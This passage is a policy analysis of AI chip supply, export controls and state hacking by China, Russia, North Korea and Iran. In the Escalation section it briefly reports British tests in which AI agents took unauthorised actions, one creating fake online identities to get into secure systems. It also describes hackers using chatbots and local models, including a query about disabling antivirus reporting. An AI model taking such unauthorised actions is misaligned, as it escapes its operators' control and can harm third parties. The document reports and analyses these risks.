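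The Russia Program's claim that Russian companies cannot train large models from scratch is probably too strong. MSU-270 would need at least nine months to repeat the main training run for DeepSeek's V3, but a cluster of 8,900 H100s could do it in about two weeks. It is unknown whether any Russian owner has that many in one cluster. For training a current frontier model, electricity would be a problem as well as chips. Russian data centres had about 2.6 gigawatts of grid capacity in April 2024, less than half of what developers plan for the Chinese city of Ulanqab alone.

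In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) blames Russia's weakness in AI on its institutions more than on sanctions. He argues that weak property rights and concentrated political power drive away the people who could build a competitive industry. He points to Nebius, a Netherlands-based company started by Yandex's founder, which sells AI computing power to Microsoft under a contract that a Russia-based company could not get.

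### Russian compute and hacking

The evidence linking these machines to cyber operations is weak. MSU-270 is run with unusual secrecy for a university computer. Outside institutes could apply to use its predecessors, but only a small, vetted group can use this one, and T-invariant's sources say even the university's own computing centre has no access. MSU-270 serves an AI institute run by Katerina Tikhonova, who is widely reported to be Putin's daughter and has named drones and the oil and gas industry as priorities for Russian AI. This supports a suspicion of military research, but none of it is evidence of hacking.

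In November 2026, Sberbank announced GigaCode Agentic, a programming agent that it had trained further with its cybersecurity department. CNews's *В Сбербанке разработана универсальная агентная модель* (2026) reports that the model can find vulnerabilities in software. A bank has good reasons to look for flaws in its own code, and the announcement doesn't connect the model to Russia's intelligence services. But attackers need the same skill, and a state-owned bank would find it hard to refuse those services a copy.

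The clearest Russian case of AI use in a cyberattack did not require Russian AI chips. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that it attributed, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group run by Russian military intelligence. The malware sent requests to a Chinese model, Qwen, hosted by the American company Hugging Face, and the model wrote the commands for searching the victim's computer.

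### North Korea's Research Center 227

Daily NK's *N. Korea ramps up cyber offensive* (2025) reported that Kim Jong Un had ordered a new hacking research centre under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence agency. The centre, called Research Center 227, was to recruit about 90 computer specialists and work around the clock. Its tasks included developing AI-based methods of stealing information and ways to defeat security systems. Its staff would develop tools for hacking groups abroad instead of attacking targets themselves.

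Daily NK, a Seoul outlet with contacts inside North Korea, based the story on one unnamed source. The American security company DTEX later described the same centre, with round-the-clock work and 90 staff, according to CyberScoop's *North Korea’s ‘state-run syndicate’ looks at cyber operations as a survival mechanism*. Daily NK had given 90 as a recruitment target. Because the details match, DTEX quite likely relied on Daily NK rather than confirming the story independently. The centre probably exists, but its results are unknown, and neither account mentions any particular chips.

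### North Korea's hardware

The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a think tank tied to South Korea's intelligence service, has reported that North Korean AI researchers use consumer Nvidia graphics cards. The institute has expertise on the North but belongs to a government in conflict with it. The claim is plausible because the cards are sold worldwide and fit in a suitcase. It is evidence that North Korea runs small AI experiments, but not that it has a computing cluster.

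Money is unlikely to be North Korea's main obstacle to getting better chips. Its hackers stole a record $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to cyberwarrior76 in the pseudonymous security newsletter *The Offline Turn*. One per cent of that would buy about 400 H100s at twice the normal price. Powering and maintaining them in North Korea would be harder than paying for them. The country also has many IT workers abroad. DTEX traced two false identities to workers in places such as Laos and Russia, where computing power is easier to rent.

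### Kimsuky's local models

The strongest evidence concerns Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. The South Korean security company Genians spent months examining logs from servers that the group used to control its malware, and published the results in August 2026. The hackers had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, free programs for running language models on one's own computer. Genians found the key files that Ollama creates the first time it runs, so someone had started the program as well as downloaded it. The hackers had also set up a GPT4All feature that answers questions from a chosen collection of documents. They could use it to search stolen files without sending them to an outside company.

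Genians found no training data or newly trained models, but it found saved Korean web pages explaining how to add AI to ordinary programs. It judges that the group is still learning. The hackers also kept using ChatGPT. One wrote a question in Korean about switching off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it into English with Google Translate and pasted it into the chatbot.

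The detailed technical traces reported by Genians are much better evidence than an anonymous tip, but Genians sells software for detecting such attacks, and nobody else has confirmed its findings. The newsletter cyberwarrior76 fairly calls them credible but uncorroborated. However, it goes too far in treating the AI-assisted sorting of stolen data as an established practice. It relies on a recovered request to look for wallet passwords and Gmail details. Genians found that text on the clipboard, but no record that anyone had submitted it to an AI system.

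The traces contain little information about the hackers' chips. The hackers had collected software libraries for running models on Nvidia cards, but this isn't enough to identify the cards they had. They would not have needed powerful hardware, since a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, which fits on an ordinary gaming card. Such a model can summarise documents and write simple code, though it is much weaker than the models that completed the British cyber ranges.

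Kimsuky had already used an AI-generated image in a July 2025 attack on a military-related organisation in South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025). That account also comes from Genians, so it does not independently support the later findings. Microsoft named two other North Korean groups among the users of ARTEX, which is separate evidence that the country's hackers use AI.

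### Iran

None of the national chip estimates that cover China also covers Iran, but Iran's official announcements suggest it has little computing capacity. Its best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with a reported speed of 0.56 PFLOPS. If that figure is for 64-bit operations, one server with eight H100s is about as fast. Iran may well have bought better machines since then, but Simorgh's speed is not evidence of how many.

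The United States has had a broad trade embargo on Iran since 1995, so Iranian buyers would need intermediaries to get American AI chips. A lawyer quoted by Gerut expects BIS to send agents to Turkey and the United Arab Emirates because, he says, controlled goods often pass through them on the way to Russia and China. Iran is close to both transit countries and has long experience of evading sanctions, so it could plausibly get chips the same way. This is an inference and doesn't establish that any AI chips reached Iran.

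Iran's technology industry is also weaker than it might have been. According to Kiselev, local versions of Amazon and Uber grew quickly in the 2010s, when sanctions kept foreign competitors out. Members of the elite then seized the successful companies, and many founders gave up. Iran therefore has fewer large private companies that could build a cluster and share it with the state, as ByteDance or Alibaba could in China.

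Evidence about Iranian hackers is better because American companies could see what they did. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that an Iranian group, Crimson Sandstorm, had used OpenAI's models to write phishing messages, get help with code and study how malware avoids detection. In January 2025, Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it had identified. Both reports describe hackers using American chips through ordinary accounts. The companies could not see what Iranian groups run on their own machines, and both reports predate the strongest open-weight models. It has not been established whether Iranian cyber units have their own AI chips.

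### Is China becoming the supplier?

On 30 November 2026 Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to customers outside China, who can rent a cluster without buying or importing a chip. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei says the system can keep a training job going for 40 days and restart it within 10 minutes of a failure. If that is accurate, customers would lose much less time per failure than the two hours assumed in the earlier example of a 10,000-chip cluster.

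TechNode does not name the countries where customers can use the service. Renting would suit a sanctioned government because no hardware has to cross a border. But it carries the same risk of exposure as other rentals, and the Chinese government could presumably also monitor the customer or cut off its access.

Russia is so far the only one of the three with documented purchases of Chinese AI chips, though most cards sold there are still Nvidia's. Russian weapons also depend on American chips. Across 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and other unmanned systems, CSIS found that American companies had made 57% of the processors, while China supplied less than 9% of all the components. Bryanski nonetheless calls China Russia's main supplier of imported electronics in sensitive sectors such as defence, which can also be true because Chinese traders resell American chips,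 as the Hong Kong company apparently did for MSU-270.

Chinese companies are also licensing their designs. Russia's Tramplin Electronics sells a processor, Irtysh, based on a design from China's Loongson. Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that Russia cannot afford to expand its computing capacity with Western chips alone and that China is its most economical alternative. He expects Moscow to resist becoming completely dependent on China. The foundries' refusal to make Russian processors suggests that Chinese companies have reservations too, at least about large, long-term sales that Washington could easily trace.

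Chinese models have spread much faster than Chinese chips. Sberbank has to wait behind ByteDance for Huawei's Ascend chips, but T-Bank could download Alibaba's Qwen model immediately, and so could the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky or an Iranian group.

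## What parallel infrastructure changes in cyber conflict

Hackers in all four countries can already download capable models and run them on a few servers. A government that builds up its own chip supply and laboratories hopes to catch up with the best American models sooner and to run more operations at once. Owning the hardware also clearly helps it keep foreign companies from seeing what it does or switching off its machines. It is harder to establish how much a shortage of chips delays a state's models or limits its attacks.

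### Lead time

Lead time is the period between the release of a leading American model and the arrival of a rival's model with similar abilities. During that period, defenders who can use the American model have a chance to find and fix flaws before hackers get an equivalent tool.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as American models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it matched a model almost seven months older. Leading open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation puts DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models across all subjects.

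A lag in months means little without a rate of progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives AISI's estimate from February 2026. It measures hacking tasks by the time a human expert would need, and finds that the length of task the best models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The leaders' advantage in task length is then:

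advantage = 2^(lag in months ÷ 4.7)

With a lag of four to seven months, the leading models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the lagging models can, and a lag of 24 months would raise that to more than 30 times.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026, exceeded this trend, so the lag in months may have shrunk while the gap in ability grew. In the joint British and American test of July 2026, NIST tested whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known browser flaws. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. But by December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on two British cyber ranges.

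*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation. The paper attributes the Chinese lag to a lack of chips and points out that executives at Chinese laboratories also name compute as a main constraint. But the lag narrowed between 2025 and 2026, when Huawei's output was still tiny compared with Nvidia's. Anthropic explains this by saying that Chinese companies got around the controls, which is plausible, since rentals alone gave them about a million H100e. The figure of 12 to 24 months is therefore a forecast of what would happen if all these routes closed together, and the paper gives no calculation for it.

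### Whether defenders use the time

Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, is the clearest attempt to use the lead. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. The fixes protected users as soon as they installed the update.

Other systems take much longer to repair. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment*, an opinion article by the intelligence analyst Emilio Iasiello, argues that organisations already struggle to fix the flaws they know about, because they lack staff, depend on old equipment or cannot interrupt their work. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If defenders fix a constant share r of the remaining flaws each month, the share still open after t months is:

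(1 − r)^t

| Lead time | Still open, fixing 20% a month | Still open, fixing 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 41% | 81% |
| 7 months | 21% | 70% |
| 12 months | 7% | 54% |
| 24 months | 0.5% | 29% |

If an organisation fixed an assumed 5% of its remaining flaws each month, most would still be open after today's lag, and more than a quarter after the longest lead Anthropic hopes for. If it fixed an assumed 10% a month instead, 48% would be open after seven months, a smaller share than if it kept to 5% and had five more months.

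The lead also helps only people who can use the better model or the fixes it produces. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reports that Washington cut off foreign access to Mythos in June. A foreign hospital still benefits when Firefox fixes a bug, but perhaps nobody has checked the specialised software that runs its machines.

Many attacks do not depend on new flaws, and a two-year lead over Chinese models does not stop an attacker from using a stolen password. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that most successful attacks on British organisations in the year to August 2026 used known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials or deception.

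### Scale

A state with more chips can run more agents at once. In the earlier example, 1,000 Ascend 910Cs ran about 1,240 agents. If Chinese agencies could use 1% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted, they could run around 45,000 agents at the same efficiency, far more than any known campaign has used.

Hackers already launch huge numbers of attacks without AI agents. Taiwan's National Security Bureau logged 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, according to Lee. These counts presumably include many automated probes that achieve nothing. Hackers lack skilled people to follow up the few probes that find a weakness, and agents could do some of that work.

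Efficient models can partly make up for fewer chips. A 100-million-token attack run on one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But V4-Pro did not get as far into the network, and list prices are only a rough guide to how many chips a model needs.

Defenders can also run many copies of a model, but people then have to check what the models find. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Chinese security company 360 says its AI has found more than 3,400, and that the authorities have validated over 100 of them. If 360's figures are right, most of its findings had yet to be confirmed, and more chips would only have added to the backlog.

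In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that reports of vulnerabilities then reached record levels, but that by September nobody had observed a proportionate increase in attacks. Hackers may have been slow to adopt the tools, or some of the new attacks may have gone unnoticed.

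### Britain's assessment to 2028

In its annual review of November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, calls it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. It also considers a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure with AI-powered malware "highly likely". In British intelligence assessments, the term conventionally means a probability of about 80% to 90%.

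In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but not to change their goals much. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects a sharp rise in incidents as attackers exploit old weaknesses in far greater numbers, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). He blames "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" more than any new method of attack. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the centre had made a similar forecast in June about known flaws in ageing technology.

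If Horne is right, chip controls will do little to prevent the rise, because a model does not have to be the best in the world to exploit known flaws. Outsiders cannot fully check the forecast because NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the assessment to 2028, draws partly on classified intelligence. The centre's job also includes persuading organisations to spend more on security.

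### Threshold or proportion

The value of a compute gap depends on what the compute is for. Some capabilities need a fixed amount, and more than that adds little. A country with a smaller stock gets there later:

delay in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Huawei's 2026 output is about 4% of Nvidia's, a 25-fold gap. Epoch AI's optimistic projection for 2030 implies that Huawei's output would roughly double each year, so it would take 4.6 years to reach Nvidia's 2026 level. If better methods also halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, Huawei's output could support the same capability as Nvidia's 2026 output after 2.3 years.

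The measured lag of four to eight months is far shorter than a 25-fold gap would imply. Under the faster assumption, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 2.2-fold gap. The two figures differ partly because the 25-fold figure compares only two companies' output. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips they bought, smuggled or rented, and they learn from American models through distillation and published research.

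CSIS argues that in the near term China needs only enough chips to reach a threshold, just as a country can deter a nuclear rival with fewer weapons than the rival has. It thinks China could already assemble a cluster as large as those used for the leading American training runs of the time. In the long run, though, it expects the threshold to rise too high for a country that gathers chips from many sources.

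Other advantages grow in proportion to compute. If two countries both double their compute every year, a 25-fold gap is still 25-fold a decade later. Anthropic argues that the gap can also widen, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, find better training methods and use its models to help build the next ones. Anthropic also cites an analysis that expects Huawei's output to equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

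Hacking fits both descriptions, depending on the target. Suppose one side can afford 100 independent attempts and the other 2,500:

| Chance of success per attempt | Success with 100 attempts | Success with 2,500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The poorer side does almost as well as the richer one against a weak network. The richer side's chance of success against a very strong network is still small, but it is 25 times higher than the poorer side's. A compute gap should therefore matter more for finding unknown flaws in well-built products than for attacks on neglected systems, which Horne expects to multiply.

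### Visibility

An American AI developer has records of its users' accounts and requests, which can reveal who those users are and what they are doing. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Martin reports that Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

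A unit that runs an open-weight model on its own servers creates no such records abroad, so investigators lose the chance to learn of an operation before it begins. They also lose the hackers' instructions to the model, which might show whether the aim was to steal data or damage a system.

Running a model privately conceals how hackers prepare and gives them more time, but they still have to send traffic to their target. Investigators can still draw on the victim's own records and the servers and internet domains the attackers used. American investigators seized the QTFY group's domains, though only after it had been active for eight years.

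Private infrastructure can also conceal a state's capabilities. CSIS suggests that China could disguise a large cluster's electricity use by building the cluster at an aluminium smelter or beside a hydroelectric dam, and that Washington might learn of a major advance one or two years late. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* argues that satellites can photograph a data centre but not the chips inside, and that a secret model could run unnoticed among thousands of commercial ones. The small number of leading AI researchers would be harder to hide, because they know one another and many have worked abroad.

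Earlier in 2026, Recorded Future News reported on leaked documents that appeared to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. The platform may also have been meant to train AI for such attacks. The documents are some of the most direct public evidence of state infrastructure for offensive AI, though Martin's summary does not mention the platform's computing power.

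### Denial

Foreign suppliers can withdraw some kinds of computing power much faster than others:

| What a state depends on | Who can stop it | When the state would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| An account with an American AI service | The developer | At once |
| Chips rented abroad | The data centre's owner | At once |
| New American chips | Washington or the seller | Over months, as needs grow |
| Foreign memory, tools and spare parts for chip factories | Suppliers and their governments | Over months or years |
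| Chips and models already in the country | Nobody abroad, without an attack | Never |

China rents about 37% of its compute abroad, by ChinaTalk's count. It could lose all of that in a day, for example in a crisis over Taiwan, and still have about 1.8 million H100 equivalents at home. Almost half of that would be Nvidia chips, which would keep working whatever Washington decided because they are already in China and don't need Nvidia's help to run.

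Domestic production matters when a crisis lasts long enough for chips to wear out or for needs to grow. At the failure rate reported for Huawei systems, a 1,000-chip cluster would have about 29 hardware failures a year. Even if each failure destroyed a chip, 97% of the cluster would still work at the end of the year. A cyber unit with a few spares could therefore keep operating through a long embargo. A laboratory that planned to train a model ten times larger would need domestic chip factories.

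### Do chip controls make networks safer?

Anthropic wants Washington to tighten the controls on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment. Its main argument about cyber security is that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American one did, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells models that compete with Chinese ones, but the argument is sound. However, it applies only to the most advanced model of the moment, and opponents of the controls can answer that delaying Chinese laboratories by a few months achieves little if most organisations do not use the time to fix their systems.

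McFaul and Bresnick support controls because the PLA uses commercial models, and delaying those models delays the PLA too. They admit that officials are deciding with incomplete information about how much American compute will help the PLA. A critic could accept their evidence and still reply that a cyber unit can keep using already published models for years, even if the next one is delayed.

Nvidia, which would gain billions of dollars from freer sales, opposes the controls. Jensen Huang has said that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. Even if he is right, the military can still use models that Chinese companies trained on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's better argument is that a hacking unit needs few chips and can find them on the grey market, so a ban on selling hundreds of thousands to commercial companies is an expensive way to hinder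 it.

Others think open-weight models have already defeated the purpose of the controls. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, argues that GLM-5.2 demonstrated what the controls were meant to prevent. Z.ai released the model openly, and in tests it was about as good at finding software flaws as one of America's most restricted systems. But an attacker must also exploit the flaws, and on the test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, lower even than Kimi K3. Supporters of the controls can add that open release gives attackers only the abilities of the latest published model, and that a shortage of chips delays the next one.

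The leak could also stop if Beijing ordered its companies to keep their best models at home. In July 2026, four ChinaTalk writers put the chance that the state would reserve a Mythos-level model for its own use between 10% and 45%. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Beijing did not block that model. If it blocked a later one, criminals and smaller states would not get access, but Chinese intelligence would have the model to itself.

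Another objection is that the controls push China to build what it can no longer buy, and they probably did speed up its self-reliance, though from a low base. OODA Loop argues more mildly that restrictions may slow a rival but probably cannot stop it for ever. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls and still cannot make enough good chips. But Huawei needed customers as well as state money, and the controls sent it many who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

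Export controls can delay Chinese models now but weaken American leverage later. A government has good reason to accept that tradeoff if it expects AI to decide the contest within two or three years, but more reason to worry about losing the ability to cut China off if it expects the rivalry to last decades. For cyber security alone, the controls probably delay the strongest Chinese models by some months and do almost nothing to stop hackers who use published models.

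### How Chinese officials see the threat

Chinese officials describe the same danger, with China as the potential target. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. He called them signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find flaws and write malware, and said such tools endangered China's critical infrastructure. He also criticised foreign export controls and closed models. Martin notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, nor did he discuss China's own use of AI in hacking.

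According to The Next Web's summary of a Bloomberg report, Chinese officials fear that Mythos could become an offensive weapon and are angry that Anthropic denies China access even for ordinary purposes. They were preparing possible responses, including sanctions and a blacklist of American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. A blacklist would do Anthropic little harm because it does not operate in China.

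The founder of 360 used this fear to argue for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. He called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could see the weaknesses in Chinese networks but China could not see those in American ones. His company sells a flaw-finding system of this kind, called Tulongfeng, so he had a commercial interest in the argument. His reasoning is still hard to dismiss, since Anthropic makes much the same case about a Chinese Mythos.

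Chinese state media go further and accuse the West of leading the weaponisation of AI. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy, who thinks Britain and its allies want to keep their ability to attack with AI while denying other countries the means to deter them. The article cites a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos for offensive cyber operations and had placed engineers inside the agency. One person close to the matter thought the model would be useful for entering Chinese or Iranian networks. It was unclear whether Anthropic's engineers were helping with active operations.

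If that report is accurate, the charge is right about the United States, because the NSA would have had direct help with a leading model from its developer. No public evidence shows that a Chinese agency has a similar arrangement. But Xiao also suggests that China is not doing this, and the record of AI-assisted intrusions by Chinese state-linked groups contradicts that claim.

### Attribution

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack and which government, if any, was behind it. Investigators usually combine intelligence from other sources with technical traces, such as servers a group has used before, habits in its code, its working hours, and its language mistakes.

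AI agents could weaken several of these clues. An agent can work at any hour, write fluent English, and produce code in the style of its model, which hackers in many countries may share. Chinese and North Korean groups have both used ARTEX, so its presence alone does not show which country is behind an attack. Private models also leave investigators without a provider's logs, though agents may leave new evidence by generating more detectable activity or repeating recognisable mistakes.

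Governments can still use other means to judge who carried out an attack. Britain and the European Union blamed a unit of Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. According to Constantin, the NCSC believes 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded. But a government that relies on secret intelligence for such a judgement has trouble proving it in public, and the accused state can deny it.

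### Deterrence

A state can deter an attack by threatening to punish the attacker or by making the attack unlikely to succeed. The threat of punishment becomes less credible as attackers become harder to identify, but a strong defence works even when nobody knows who the attacker is.

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead in AI to deter aggression. Such a lead might deter a major attack on power or water supplies, since China would have to expect a damaging response. It is less likely to deter spying. QTFY worked for Chinese state clients for eight years even though American cyber power was already formidable. Lee describes hacking against Taiwan as industrial-scale espionage that shuts nothing down, and few governments would risk a larger conflict in response to that.

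A country can display a missile without making it useless, but if it reveals a flaw in an enemy's network, the enemy can repair it. This limits the comparison with nuclear weapons that both CSIS and 360's founder make. A hidden AI model also cannot deter anyone who does not know about it. A government that wants deterrence therefore has to reveal something about its capabilities, which a government that wants to spy has every reason to avoid.

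### Escalation

The access a spy needs to read a power company's files may be the same access a saboteur needs to cut the power, so a defender who discovers an intruder has to guess the intruder's purpose. A state could use AI agents to enter dozens of networks in one week merely to collect information, and the target might reasonably mistake this for preparation for war.

A state that holds access to an enemy's systems for use in wartime may fear that the enemy's AI will soon find and fix the vulnerability it relies on. During a crisis, that fear would give it a reason to use the access sooner than planned. This has not been documented, but it follows from the speed with which AI can help defenders fix vulnerabilities.

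Agents can also go beyond their orders. Guo and Li cite a Reuters report on British tests in which agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions, including one that created fake online identities to get into secure systems. In a real operation, an agent might enter a hospital or a nuclear command network that its operators meant to avoid. Both governments have reasons to prevent this. In September, China's internet regulator published a voluntary framework that lists "loss of control" among the core risks of AI.

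### Chip factories and data centres as targets

Governments do not publish target lists, so we can only infer what they would do to each other's chip factories and data centres in a war. A government has an incentive to attack computing power that it cannot deny an adversary by other means. The United States can stop Chinese companies from using rented chips in Malaysia by pressuring the owner, so it has no need to attack those chips. It has no such power over a cluster in Inner Mongolia, so if American leaders believed that cluster was essential to a Chinese military operation, sabotage or bombing would be the only way to shut it down quickly.

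Chip factories are probably more vulnerable than their physical security suggests. In August 2018 a variant of the WannaCry malware halted production at several TSMC plants for up to three days. It had arrived with software for a new machine and was not aimed at the company. A deliberate attacker could try to do lasting damage, or alter a process slightly so that yields fell for months before anyone found the cause. Since making a chip takes months, even a successful attack would do little to reduce the computing power available that week, so this kind of attack would make more sense in a long war.

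Data centres are a more immediate target, and an attacker might only have to cut off their electricity or cooling. The many centres planned around Ulanqab, for example, will all need both. The attempt on Poland's grid shows that states are willing to attack power systems. A hacking unit with a few servers would be much harder to stop this way, because it could run them on a small generator or move them to another building.

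Under the laws of war, a commercial data centre becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs an army's models alongside hospital records and payment systems might meet that test, but an attacker would still have to weigh the harm to civilians. The same rules would apply to American data centres that serve the Pentagon or the NSA.

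China's parallel chip supply also weakens one of its economic reasons for avoiding a war over Taiwan. Damage to TSMC's plants there would badly hurt American AI developers but do much less harm to Huawei, which now gets its logic dies from SMIC. China has less to lose from a halt in Taiwan as its own production improves. It would still lose a great deal in 2026, because the Nvidia chips that its companies rent and smuggle come from the same Taiwanese factories.
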